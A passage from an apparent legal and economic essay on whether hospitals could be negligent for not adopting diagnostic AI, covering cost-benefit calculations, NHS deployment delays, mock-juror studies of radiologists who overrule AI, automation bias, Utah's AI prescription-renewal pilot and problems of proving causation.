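This second result depends on counting the burden that false alarms place on healthy patients. The hospital itself spends only $13 a scan, so a court that ignored that burden would find the hospital negligent even on the cautious figures.

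A small clinic that reads 4,000 scans a year and needs the same $400,000 of installation, training and checks would spend $100 a scan on them instead of $8. Its full cost would rise to $122 a scan, so it would not be negligent even on the best estimate.

| | Saving per scan | Full cost per scan | Negligent to do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, best estimate | $100 | $30 | Yes |
| Hospital, cautious estimate | $20 | $30 | No |
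| Clinic, best estimate | $100 | $122 | No |
| Clinic, cautious estimate | $20 | $122 | No |

The clinic's defence differs from the railway's claim, which the court rejected in the coupler case, that it could not afford safer equipment. The railway could have bought the same safety as its rivals at the same price per car, whereas the clinic would pay about four times as much as the hospital for the same protection. But if the clinic could halve its fixed costs by sharing the work with a neighbour, the full cost would fall to $72 and it would have to buy the system. It might also have to send difficult scans to a hospital that had one.

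### What adoption has cost so far

The assumption that fixed costs are high has some support. Berz counts 29 compliance steps, 20 of them legally necessary, on the NHS's list for organisations that adopt AI, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All adopters' guidance*. One compulsory step is to meet a clinical safety standard called DCB0160. According to the Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the developer must meet a separate standard, so a hospital cannot rely on the developer's paperwork alone. Most of this work is the same whether a hospital reads 4,000 scans or 50,000.

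A programme to put AI into chest diagnosis shows how long deployment can take. In 2023 NHS England provided £21 million for 66 trusts, an average of about £320,000 each. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the twelve regional networks that bought the software. The organisers had expected contracts by November 2023, but the three networks studied most closely signed between March and September 2024. Only 24 trusts were using the software in November 2024, and 43 in June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

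Buying together saved the trusts less work than one might expect. They had different computer systems, so technicians often had to connect the software separately at each trust. Many trusts would not accept safety documents written on another trust's template, and some approval committees met infrequently. Dedicated project managers helped a lot, but not every trust had one.

Because of these delays, a patient whose scan was misread in early 2024 could hardly blame a trust for lacking software that its network was still buying. But by June 2025, a trust without the software would have had to explain why 43 others had managed to get it.

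The software itself is cheap. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, put the licence for breast screening software at £2.02 a scan, plus £3.89 for computer systems, governance and staff time. A human reader costs £25.11 a scan. They then simulated 100,000 women invited to NHS screening from the age of 50, using accuracy figures from ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study of AI as a third reader. They measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health.

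| Who reads the scan | Lifetime cost per woman, compared with now | QALYs gained per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (current practice) | – | – | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | £31 less | 0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Two people and AI | £73 more | 0.00023 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | £160 less | 0.00009 | 1,535 |

The software's value for money depends on whether it replaces a human reader. Adding it to two readers improves health the most, but at £317,423 per QALY, far above the £20,000 limit for good value in the NHS that Hill and Roadevin used. Using it in place of one reader improves health and saves money.

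A court using Hand's method might be more generous than the NHS. Adding AI to two readers costs about £7.3 million per 100,000 women and prevents 54 deaths, or roughly £135,000 a death, which many juries would think cheap. The true figure is higher, because the model discounts future costs but this sum does not discount deaths that are decades away. But the hospital could prevent 39 of those deaths and spend less than it does now by replacing one reader with AI. Keeping the second reader as well would prevent another 15, at nearly £700,000 each. The case for requiring AI plus two readers is therefore much weaker than it would be at £135,000 a death.

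The bottom row of the table shows a flaw in the formula. AI alone saves so much money that it beats human readers on a simple sum of costs and benefits even if health gets slightly worse. Its effect on health plausibly ranges from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094. At £20,000 per QALY, the worst case is a loss of about £15 a woman, against a saving of £160. A health service might reasonably accept that trade, but spending more than necessary on a patient is not in itself careless towards her. A court should therefore add to the formula a condition that the system must reduce the harm.

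Hill and Roadevin had to take their licence price from a different product, and they assumed that AI finds the same mix of early and late cancers as people do. If it finds more harmless cancers, the costs will be higher. Other studies have larger gaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* reports on the health economist Lucy Gregory's review of 31 economic studies of AI in radiology. Nearly all found their tool cost-effective, but fewer than half counted the cost of adopting it. A defendant could fairly attack an expert who relied on a study that left out that cost.

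### The best estimate or a cautious one?

The choice of estimate reversed the hospital's position in the invented example, so lawyers would argue about it.

The first argument for using the best estimate is that civil claims need only be proved more likely than not, which is far less demanding than using the cautious figure. If the trial's best estimate was 3 in 10,000 and the rate could plausibly be as high as 3.8, it could usually also be as low as 2.2, which would make the saving $180 a scan. If 2.2 and 3.8 are the ends of an ordinary 95 per cent range, there is about a 96 per cent chance that the system is worth more than its $30 cost. A court that used the cautious figure would excuse the hospital despite those odds. It would also reward ignorance, because the less research anyone did, the wider the range would be and the safer a hospital would be from liability if it did nothing.

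Defendants can argue with good reason that published results tend to make new products look better than they are, as Gregory's review suggests, and that a hospital's own patients may differ from those in the trial. The costs are also more certain than the benefits, because the hospital knows what it will pay and that some healthy people will have biopsies. A careful manager might want strong evidence before changing the care of 50,000 people a year, and regulators ask for strong evidence before approving a drug. Negligence requires unreasonable conduct, and two reasonable hospitals could interpret the same trial differently.

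Most of these arguments justify correcting the best estimate rather than replacing it with the worst plausible one. A court that thought the trial had exaggerated the benefit could halve it to $50 a scan, and the hospital would still have to buy the system. The defendants' last point is harder to dismiss, and it matters most in medicine. If the profession's experts had weighed the risks and chosen the cautious figure, an English judge would probably not call their choice illogical. The same argument would be less useful to a haulage firm deciding whether to buy automatic brakes, because a court would weigh the risks itself.

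### When is it reasonable to wait?

A hospital may think a system is worth buying but prefer to wait. AI products change every few months, so a hospital that signs a contract in spring may find a better and cheaper product on sale by autumn. If it switched, it would have to repeat the installation, training and safety checks.

If the hypothetical hospital waits six months, it will read 25,000 scans without the system, and the best estimate is that two or three patients will suffer serious harm the system would have prevented. After subtracting the cost of using the system, the delay loses about $1.75 million in benefits. The hospital should therefore buy now, even if that meant paying the full $400,000 in fixed costs again in the autumn.

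On the cautious estimate, however, the system costs $10 a scan more than it saves, so a six-month delay avoids a loss of $250,000 and leaves time to find out which estimate is right. Waiting is therefore easiest to defend when the evidence is closely balanced and better evidence is coming. British hospitals have this reason to wait in breast screening, because EDITH, a trial that Hill and Roadevin describe, will cover nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. Better cost figures should come too, since *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, the plan for the next stage of research on the chest programme, includes a study of what the software costs in practice.

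Rapid change in AI systems is a weaker excuse for waiting than it first appears. A hospital that declines this year's system because next year's will be better can give the same reason every year, and if it does, its patients will never benefit from any version. Evidence that an old version was worth buying normally strengthens the case for its successor, even if the hospital has to test the update on its own scans.

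Some advice to hospitals goes further in favour of delay. Medical Economics' *Cost is the wrong way to judge medical AI, physicians argue* (2026) describes a framework that recommends postponing a system if the hospital cannot specify its intended effects on patients, staff and quality. This is sensible, since a hospital that does not know what a tool is for will probably use it badly. But the lack of a plan should not be a lasting defence, because a hospital can make one whenever it chooses. A court might ask what the hospital did while it waited, and six months of running the software in "shadow mode" would be a good answer. Several NHS trusts did this with their chest software, which read scans without affecting anyone's care.

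### The penalty for going first

The formula treats hospitals the same whether or not they adopt a system, but the law often does not. *Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) argues that this unequal treatment discourages people from inventing and adopting better methods.

They imagine a doctor, Jane, who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries after car accidents. It costs the same as the usual method but leaves 2 per cent of patients with permanent spinal damage instead of 5 per cent. Suppose each method is used on 1,000 patients and compensation for each injury is $100,000. The usual method injures 50 people, but its users can defend every lawsuit by pointing to custom. Jane's method injures 20, and she may have to compensate all of them, at $2 million. Custom can therefore make the safer method more expensive for doctors to use, even though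 it injures 30 fewer people.

Many American states also exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, which makes a new method harder to defend in court, as Parchomovsky and Stein point out. The same rule could hurt a patient who sues over a failure to use AI, if her expert relied on a system that the profession had not yet accepted.

There is some evidence that doctors respond to rules of this kind. In a 2015 article in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, law professor Mark Geistfeld describes research by Michael Frakes and colleagues. When states began judging doctors by national standards instead of local custom, local rates of surgery moved towards the national rate. The patients had not changed, so the doctors were probably following the law.

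The penalty is smaller for AI that only adds to normal care, because a radiologist who reads a scan in the usual way and then checks the software has still followed custom. It is large for a screening service that replaces one of its two readers with AI. If the remaining reader and the software both miss a tumour, the patient's lawyer will ask why there was no second radiologist. Yet Hill and Roadevin found that replacing one reader was good value, while adding AI to both readers, which is legally safer, failed their cost test. Fear of lawsuits could therefore push hospitals towards the version that is hardest to justify economically, or away from AI altogether.

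Parchomovsky and Stein proposed that courts either stop privileging custom and compare costs and benefits directly, or keep the custom rules and give proven innovations the same protection. They preferred to risk losing custom's predictability because they thought the value of innovation was almost limitless. That is true of innovation as a whole but not of any particular product, and a court has to judge one product at a time.

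Geistfeld thought existing law could accommodate unusual patients. He argued that because custom develops around typical patients, a doctor should be able to depart from it for a patient whose circumstances are significantly different, and the patient should be able to sue if the doctor does not. He was reviewing a proposal by Anna Laakmann to protect doctors who consider the general evidence and agree with an informed patient to try a new approach. Her rule would reduce the liability risk for a doctor who used AI in this way, but she was less clear about whether a doctor who never suggested AI should be liable.

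Courts have also been lenient about faults that nobody could have expected in a new system. In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), the plugs on a new system of fire hydrants froze in exceptionally cold weather, and water flooded a house. The jury found the company negligent, but the appeal court set the verdict aside because nobody had enough experience of how the system behaved in such cold. A hospital whose software failed in a way that no test had revealed could make the same argument, but only the first time that failure occurred.

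### New devices and new ways to be careless

In a 1988 article, the legal scholar Mark Grady explained why safer technology can lead to more negligence claims. He distinguished durable precautions, which last once bought, from nondurable ones, which people must remember to repeat. In *The American Negligence Rule*, Grady (2019) compares durable precautions to capital and nondurable ones to labour, and notes that people usually need both. For example, a fire escape is durable, but somebody has to keep inspecting it.

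*Technology & Torts* (De Mot and Depoorter, 2010) turns the 1988 argument into a mathematical model and uses the dialysis machine as an example. Before the machine existed, a patient whose kidneys failed died of the disease and nobody was to blame. A hospital that buys the machine can keep the patient alive, but nurses must connect it properly, test it and check it regularly. They can make a mistake at any of those steps, so some of the risk to the patient now comes from human error instead of the disease.

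Reasonable training does not prevent every lapse. In one of De Mot and Depoorter's examples, a nurse has to check a machine 500 times. With $5,000 of training, the nurse remembers 99 per cent of the checks and forgets five. Each forgotten check has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, so the expected loss is $10,000. Perfect memory would need another $20,000 of training, which is more than the loss it would prevent. The hospital has therefore met the Hand formula's standard without buying it, but if one of the five lapses injures a patient, the law generally treats the lapse as negligent. De Mot and Depoorter call areas where this happens "pockets of strict liability" within negligence law.

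Software that marks scans creates many such chances. Suppose the invented hospital's system marks one scan in ten, or 5,000 a year, and its radiologists overlook one mark in 500. They would overlook ten marks a year, and if one mark in twelve is right, about one of those ten patients would have a tumour. The radiologist might have missed that tumour without the software and still met the professional standard, but now the patient's lawyer has a record showing that the hospital's own system found the tumour and nobody acted.

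*Mindlessness and Nondurable Precautions* disputes that the law is so strict. It concludes from the cases that courts do consider the effort of remembering, and that juries may find it reasonable to have forgotten. Grady's later article partly agrees. American juries have excused pharmacists who dispensed the wrong drug and surgeons who left sponges inside patients. But juries do not have to excuse such lapses, and Grady finds that judges hardly ever overturn a verdict against a person who lapsed in a routine, repeated task. Judges are much more willing to overturn a verdict that a defendant should have bought a device that was not worth its cost.

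The formula therefore protects the hospital's decision not to buy AI more than it would protect its radiologists' daily use of the system. Cooter and Porat, in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, argue that liability for reasonable lapses distorts people's choices about what to do as well as how carefully to do it. A hospital worried about overlooked marks could set the software to mark fewer scans. Its radiologists would then have fewer marks to overlook, but the software would leave more tumours unmarked.

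## Does a duty to use AI become a duty to obey it or hand over the decision?

A radiologist might overlook the software's mark on a scan through inattention, or she might see it and wrongly decide that it is harmless. In the second case, she has met any duty to use the AI system, but the patient's lawyer would still ask why she trusted herself over a more accurate machine. If patients usually win on that argument, doctors will stop overruling the software, and the duty to use it will in practice become a duty to follow it.

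In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argued that malpractice law, the part of negligence law that applies to professionals, would first make hospitals use AI, then make doctors obey it, and finally help push doctors out of diagnosis altogether. They thought patients could end up worse off.

### How the law could push doctors out

Froomkin and colleagues' argument assumes that AI has become demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, such as reading scans. In states that judge doctors by reasonable care, a hospital would have to use it unless the cost was very high. In states that still judge them by customary practice, the duty would come later, once most specialists used it. They expected AI to spread faster than earlier inventions. An early MRI scanner cost about $2 million, plus $1 million to install, but a hospital can send its scans to software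 that runs elsewhere.

A doctor who overruled the system would then be "taking a terrible malpractice risk", because if the patient came to harm, the patient's lawyer could prove that the machine was right more often than the doctor. Froomkin and colleagues pointed to aviation, where a court may infer negligence from a pilot's decision to switch from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. Few doctors would dare to reject a plausible diagnosis, though they would still have to reject an absurd one.

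Hospitals would also consider cost. A hospital that pays for software and keeps all its radiologists spends more than before, so it saves money only by employing fewer of them. Each remaining radiologist would check more of the software's results each day, and check them less carefully, while staying liable for all of them. Eventually the radiologists would rebel, the cost of insuring them would cancel the savings, or the hospital would decide that their checks added nothing.

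Medical students would avoid a shrinking specialty, and its expertise would fade. But AI development depends on that expertise, because many systems that read scans learned from images that panels of doctors had labelled. When a manufacturer brings out a sharper scanner, the software needs newly labelled images. An old system can sometimes supply the labels if technicians image each patient with both the old and new equipment. That is easy with photographs of skin, but with CT scans it would expose many people to extra radiation.

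The loss would be more serious if AI chose the treatment too. If a system always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer, nobody finds out whether radiotherapy would have worked better. Froomkin and colleagues feared that such a system could settle on the second-best treatment without anyone being able to tell, though they did not claim that it must get worse.

Froomkin and colleagues considered several remedies. If the law excused doctors from using AI, patients would lose the benefit of it. If it protected doctors who overruled AI unless they were grossly negligent, doctors would overrule it too often. They preferred to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a human doctor. They admitted that this would be expensive, that some patients might no longer be able to afford care, and that doctors would have fewer useful corrections to make as AI improved.

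### What has happened since 2019

The law has changed more slowly than Froomkin and colleagues suggested. No court appears to have required a hospital to use AI, even for breast screening, where the evidence is strong. They also underestimated the work of installing software. That work delayed the NHS chest programme by many months.

Froomkin and colleagues imagined a machine that outperformed doctors by itself, but the Swedish screening trial tested software together with radiologists. A court that relied on that trial would require both the software and a radiologist. This is close to the remedy Froomkin and colleagues proposed, and the court could require it without any change in the law.

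Hospitals have not cut their radiologists so far. Froomkin and colleagues quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that medical schools should stop training them. But Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 per cent since 2016, to more than 400. The signs were already mixed in 2019, when a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of AI had put many students off radiology, while the share of applicants choosing it in the United States was the highest since 2010.

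Doctors have ordered more scans over the same period, so faster reading has gone into extra work instead of job cuts. That might not last in a screening programme, where the number of women invited is roughly fixed. Radiologists in the AI group of the Swedish trial did 44 per cent fewer readings, and a health service short of money could respond by cutting posts.

The worry about training data looks weaker than it did. Researchers can label a mammogram by what later happened to the woman, as Google's team did when it counted cancers that emerged over 39 months. Froomkin and colleagues knew about this method, but they thought that few hospitals linked images to outcomes and that results would take years to arrive. Countries with good cancer registries can now label images this way routinely. The language models that beat doctors on written cases learned mostly from general text rather than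 from diagnoses that specialists labelled for the purpose.

Outcome records contain no results for the untried treatment. Doctors who occasionally overruled the AI would add some, but they would do so for unusual patients, which makes the comparison unfair. A randomised trial of the two treatments would give a much better answer, and hospitals could run one even if AI normally made the choice.

### How mock jurors treat a doctor who disagrees

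The claim that overruling AI is legally dangerous is the easiest part of the argument to test. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment came too late.

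Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study that randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of a story about a radiologist who missed an abnormality. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the radiologist had used an AI system that either also missed the abnormality or found it. Some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes.

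In the brain-bleed case, about 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). In the lung-cancer case, 78.7 per cent did so when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often it wrongly cleared scans reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

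Jurors had some reason to be harsher on a radiologist whom the software had warned. How much harsher they should be depends on how often the warnings are right, and a trial can mislead them about that. If one mark in 12 is a real tumour, a radiologist who dismisses all 12 is right 11 times. No one sues over those 11, so the jury hears only about the missed tumour, which makes the software look more reliable than it is and the radiologist look stubborn. A defence lawyer should therefore try to put the rate of false alarms in evidence.

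Fear of such verdicts could make doctors order tests they think are pointless, exposing patients to anxiety and extra scans. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have a strong incentive to go along with the software because a mistaken disagreement can be held against them. Doctors would mainly learn to obey the software's alarms, since a radiologist who orders a test after the software has cleared a scan is unlikely to be sued.

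The mathematical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) suggests that the overall level of liability also affects how much doctors use AI. Doctors in the model use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry about being sued for relying on it. They use it too much when liability is high, partly because developers then have a stronger incentive to make the AI accurate.

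### Looking twice

In March 2026 the same team published a second experiment, in *Nature Health*, that varied how the radiologist worked. All 282 participants read about the brain bleed, and in both versions the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly cleared it. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, and in the other the radiologist read it first without AI and again after seeing the flag.

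AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) after two. The second figure is about the same as when the earlier study's jurors heard nothing about AI. Reading before consulting the software seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with it.

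This is useful advice for a hospital, but it should make courts uneasy. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, and the radiologist who looked twice missed the bleed both times. Jurors may have taken the extra reading as proof of care, or as proof that the radiologist had an independent opinion. The experiment did not examine whether the extra reading prevents injuries. It also takes time that the software was supposed to save.

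### When jurors forgive a doctor for ignoring AI

Other experiments suggest that jurors do not automatically favor following an AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 American adults in March 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

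In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and doctors at four German university hospitals. They included doctors because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

| Average rating (7 = most reasonable) | AI advised standard dose, doctor accepted | AI advised standard dose, doctor rejected | AI advised nonstandard dose, doctor accepted | AI advised nonstandard dose, doctor rejected |
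|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. But when the AI recommended the unusual dose, a doctor who refused and gave the standard one was rated a little over half a point lower in 2020 than a doctor who accepted. By 2023 that difference was too small to distinguish from chance in any group.

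These results only appear to conflict with Bernstein's. A radiologist who sees a suspicious mark and does nothing has gone against the software and probably also against what colleagues would do. The doctor who refused to give five times the normal dose went against the software but followed usual practice. Jurors seem to punish doctors who go against both the software and usual practice. If so, Froomkin and colleagues were right about the pressure on radiologists but too pessimistic about treatment, where following usual practice can still protect a doctor until AI changes that practice.

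The pressure may also be weakening. Tobia and colleagues expected it to grow as AI became more common, but among American adults the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Differences between the two groups of participants could explain part of the fall. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the pattern was the same both times, but a penalty less than half as large matters less to a doctor deciding whether to speak up.

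No participant in any of these studies heard expert witnesses question each other or argued the case with 11 other jurors. The cancer experiments also used only one story and had participants rate reasonableness instead of giving a verdict. English judges would probably behave more like the German doctors, who were the most lenient group, than like the American jurors, because English judges rely on medical experts and ask much the same question as the one on the rating scale, whether responsible colleagues could have done the same.

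### Do doctors lose their skills?

A doctor can sensibly overrule a machine only if she could do the job without it. The best-known evidence that AI erodes this ability comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after the centres started using it for some patients. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. The doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only about three months before and three months after.

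A fall of six percentage points is large, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers did not randomly choose which patients had AI, so the groups may have differed. Doctors also found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of the patients they examined with AI, a lower rate than before they had it. Since randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, something else had probably changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided skill regularly, but it does not prove that a few months of using AI damages that skill.

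Loss of skill would also distort the legal comparison. Courts ask how much harm AI prevents compared with a doctor working alone. If using AI makes doctors worse at working alone, the benefit of having it grows, and so does the case for requiring it, even if the software has not improved. Hospitals would also be more vulnerable if the system failed.

### Approving results without checking them

Even experienced doctors often miss a machine's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from AI, and the researchers had deliberately made some of these wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced got about 45 per cent right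 and the least experienced about 20 per cent.

Practice does not necessarily correct this. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. The doctors could see that patients recovered at the same rate whatever their label, but they still gave the treatment more often to patients labelled sensitive and judged it more effective for them. The same happened when the treatment did not work for anybody.

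Froomkin and colleagues proposed keeping doctors involved, partly to catch the machine's errors and partly to supply independent judgments for training the next machine. Doctors who see the machine's answer first may do neither, yet the law would still hold them responsible, as they know. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about colleagues relying on AI without thinking critically, which could itself be negligent. One was also concerned about how a record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice would affect a doctor's liability.

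Review is more likely to be meaningful if the doctor commits to an opinion before seeing the software's, has enough time for each case, and is tested on whether she notices errors. Airport security services test their staff this way by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays they check. A hospital could plant wrong results among the real ones, as long as it removed them before they reached a patient. If doctors caught almost none of them, the hospital would know that their review was a formality.

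A law that required human review everywhere would require worse results wherever doctors' changes make the results worse on average. Froomkin and colleagues accepted that some patients would lose in this way, and they did not expect their rule to be permanent. A better law would require review for as long as tests show that it helps, or until a trial shows that the software does as well without it.

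### Should doctors defer?

The moral argument for deference applies even without the threat of a lawsuit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch (2021) argued that doctors ought to base their decisions on the best knowledge available, so if an AI system reliably outperforms them, they are obliged to align their verdicts with it. A doctor who preferred her own opinion would be acting much like one who ignored a better-informed specialist. They did not welcome this conclusion, because if nobody can understand how the best systems reach their answers, the doctor cannot explain the decision to the patient or really make it with them.

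An AI system's being better on average doesn't show that a doctor should always defer to it. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, a system diagnoses 90 correctly and a doctor 80. They are both right about 74, only the system is right about 16, only the doctor is right about 6, and both are wrong about the other 4. If the doctor always defers, 90 patients get the right diagnosis. If she overrules the system for eight patients, and she is right about five of them and the system about the other three, 92 do. If she is right about only three and the system about the other five, 88 do.

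The doctor therefore needs to recognise the cases in which she knows better. If she remembers that the spot on the lung is an old scar, she has information that the software may lack, and she should use it. If she merely feels confident, she should be more careful, because where AI alone has outperformed people alone, people with AI help have on average done worse than the AI alone. This supports a duty to follow the system unless there is a specific reason not to, which is weaker than a duty to obey it.

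### Reasons, refusal and responsibility

Alex London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argued that a lack of explanation is not a good reason to reject an accurate system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium works. Many treatments with plausible explanations have also turned out to be useless or harmful. London thought that doctors should ask for proof that a system works reliably at a particular task, and should not prefer a less accurate one because it is easier to understand.

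This is convincing for a system that has been through good trials. Explanations are more valuable before the trials, because they can expose a mistake early. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes programs from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One wrongly learned that asthma lowered the risk, because the hospital had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved them. The researchers noticed the error because they could read that program's rules. They then decided not to use a more accurate neural network, because it might have learned the same error without anyone being able to see it.

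Patients are also entitled to an explanation. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of the reasonable alternatives. A doctor can often do this without knowing how the software works. For example, she can tell a patient that the software has marked a spot on his lung, that most spots it marks are harmless, and that another scan would show whether this one is.

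Choosing a treatment is harder to delegate, because the best choice depends on what the patient wants. Patients differ, for example, in whether they would accept severe side effects for a few more months of life. Froomkin and colleagues noted that an AI system is optimized for a fixed measure of success, while a doctor can weigh benefits and harms differently for each patient. A system could ask patients about their priorities, but someone has to make sure that it does and that they understand the question.

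Competent adults can refuse treatment, and Ploug and Holm (2020) argued in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* that patients should also be able to refuse AI. A hospital that respected an informed refusal would not be negligent for reading the scan without software. But the right to refuse AI does not entitle a patient to a second radiologist regardless of cost, and if few patients refuse, the hospital may have hardly anyone left who reads scans unaided.

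The last objection is that a machine cannot answer for its mistakes. Keeping a doctor in charge solves this only if the doctor has real control. According to Bettelheim, researchers at Johns Hopkins found that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the health systems that adopted it or the regulators. The researchers thought this unfairly shifted responsibility onto the human operator. Froomkin and colleagues feared that an overworked reviewer would become a "crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system she cannot control.

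It would be fairer for the hospital to answer for delegated decisions, because it chose the system and can monitor it. English hospitals already owe patients a duty that they cannot pass on to a supplier. The position is less secure when the only defendant is a software company. Froomkin and colleagues noted that if doctors were no longer involved in treatment, claims might move from malpractice to product liability, which is poorly suited to software.

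### Utah's automatic prescription renewals

Utah is testing delegation to AI on a fairly simple decision. Under an agreement with the health technology company Doctronic, announced on 6 January 2026, AI can renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah's Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the programme covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression.

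Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the renewal procedure. The system confirms the patient's identity and that they are in Utah. A chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and whether the patient has been taking the drug. If the system finds a warning sign, it refers the case to a human clinician. Otherwise it sends the prescription to the pharmacy, and the patient pays $4. In the first phase, a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

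Utah chose prescription renewals, a decision in which the AI has little room to do harm. Another clinician has already made the diagnosis and picked the drug, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled drugs or changing treatment plans. The alternative to the AI is also often worse than renewal by a careful doctor, because some patients cannot get or afford an appointment and may run out of their medicine.

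In May Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in six or seven of every 100 cases. Doctors were still reviewing the AI's work when the article appeared.

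That rate of disagreement is hard to interpret. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, the sample was small, and nobody knows how often two doctors would disagree about the same renewals. If the reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, they may have agreed too readily. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has begun an independent review, which would be most informative if its doctors decided each case without seeing the AI's recommendation.

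In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the office also considered whether the AI should have to see patients' existing medical records, weighing the benefits against the information American clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison, because a doctor renewing a prescription in a hurry may not look at the full record either.

The agreement permits delegation but does not require it, so a Utah clinic whose doctors renew every prescription themselves is not breaching any duty. Before the state lets the system work without prior review, it needs to know what the doctors objected to in those six or seven cases. If they mostly wanted a routine blood test first, the company could add a question to the chatbot, but if they were stopping dangerous drug combinations, the system is not ready to work alone.

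## How could an injured person prove that AI would have prevented the harm?

A court might agree that a hospital should have had a scan-reading system and still dismiss a patient's claim, because the patient must also prove that the software would probably have marked the tumour and that someone would have acted on it in time. The cargo owners in the tugboat case had unusually good evidence on both points, because four captains who heard the forecast took shelter.

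### The average and the patient

Suppose 1,000 people have a tumour on a scan. Radiologists working alone find 800 and miss 200, and an AI system would catch 60 of the 200, or 30 per cent. That is a large benefit for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. But radiologists would have missed the other 140 even with the software, so a patient whose tumour was missed, and who has no other evidence, can show only a 30 per cent chance that it would have caught his. He needs more than 50 per cent, so his claim would fail, as would those of the other 199, although the lack of software harmed 60 of the 200. If the system caught 60 per cent of missed tumours, all 200 could prove that it would have prevented the harm, including 80 it would not have helped.

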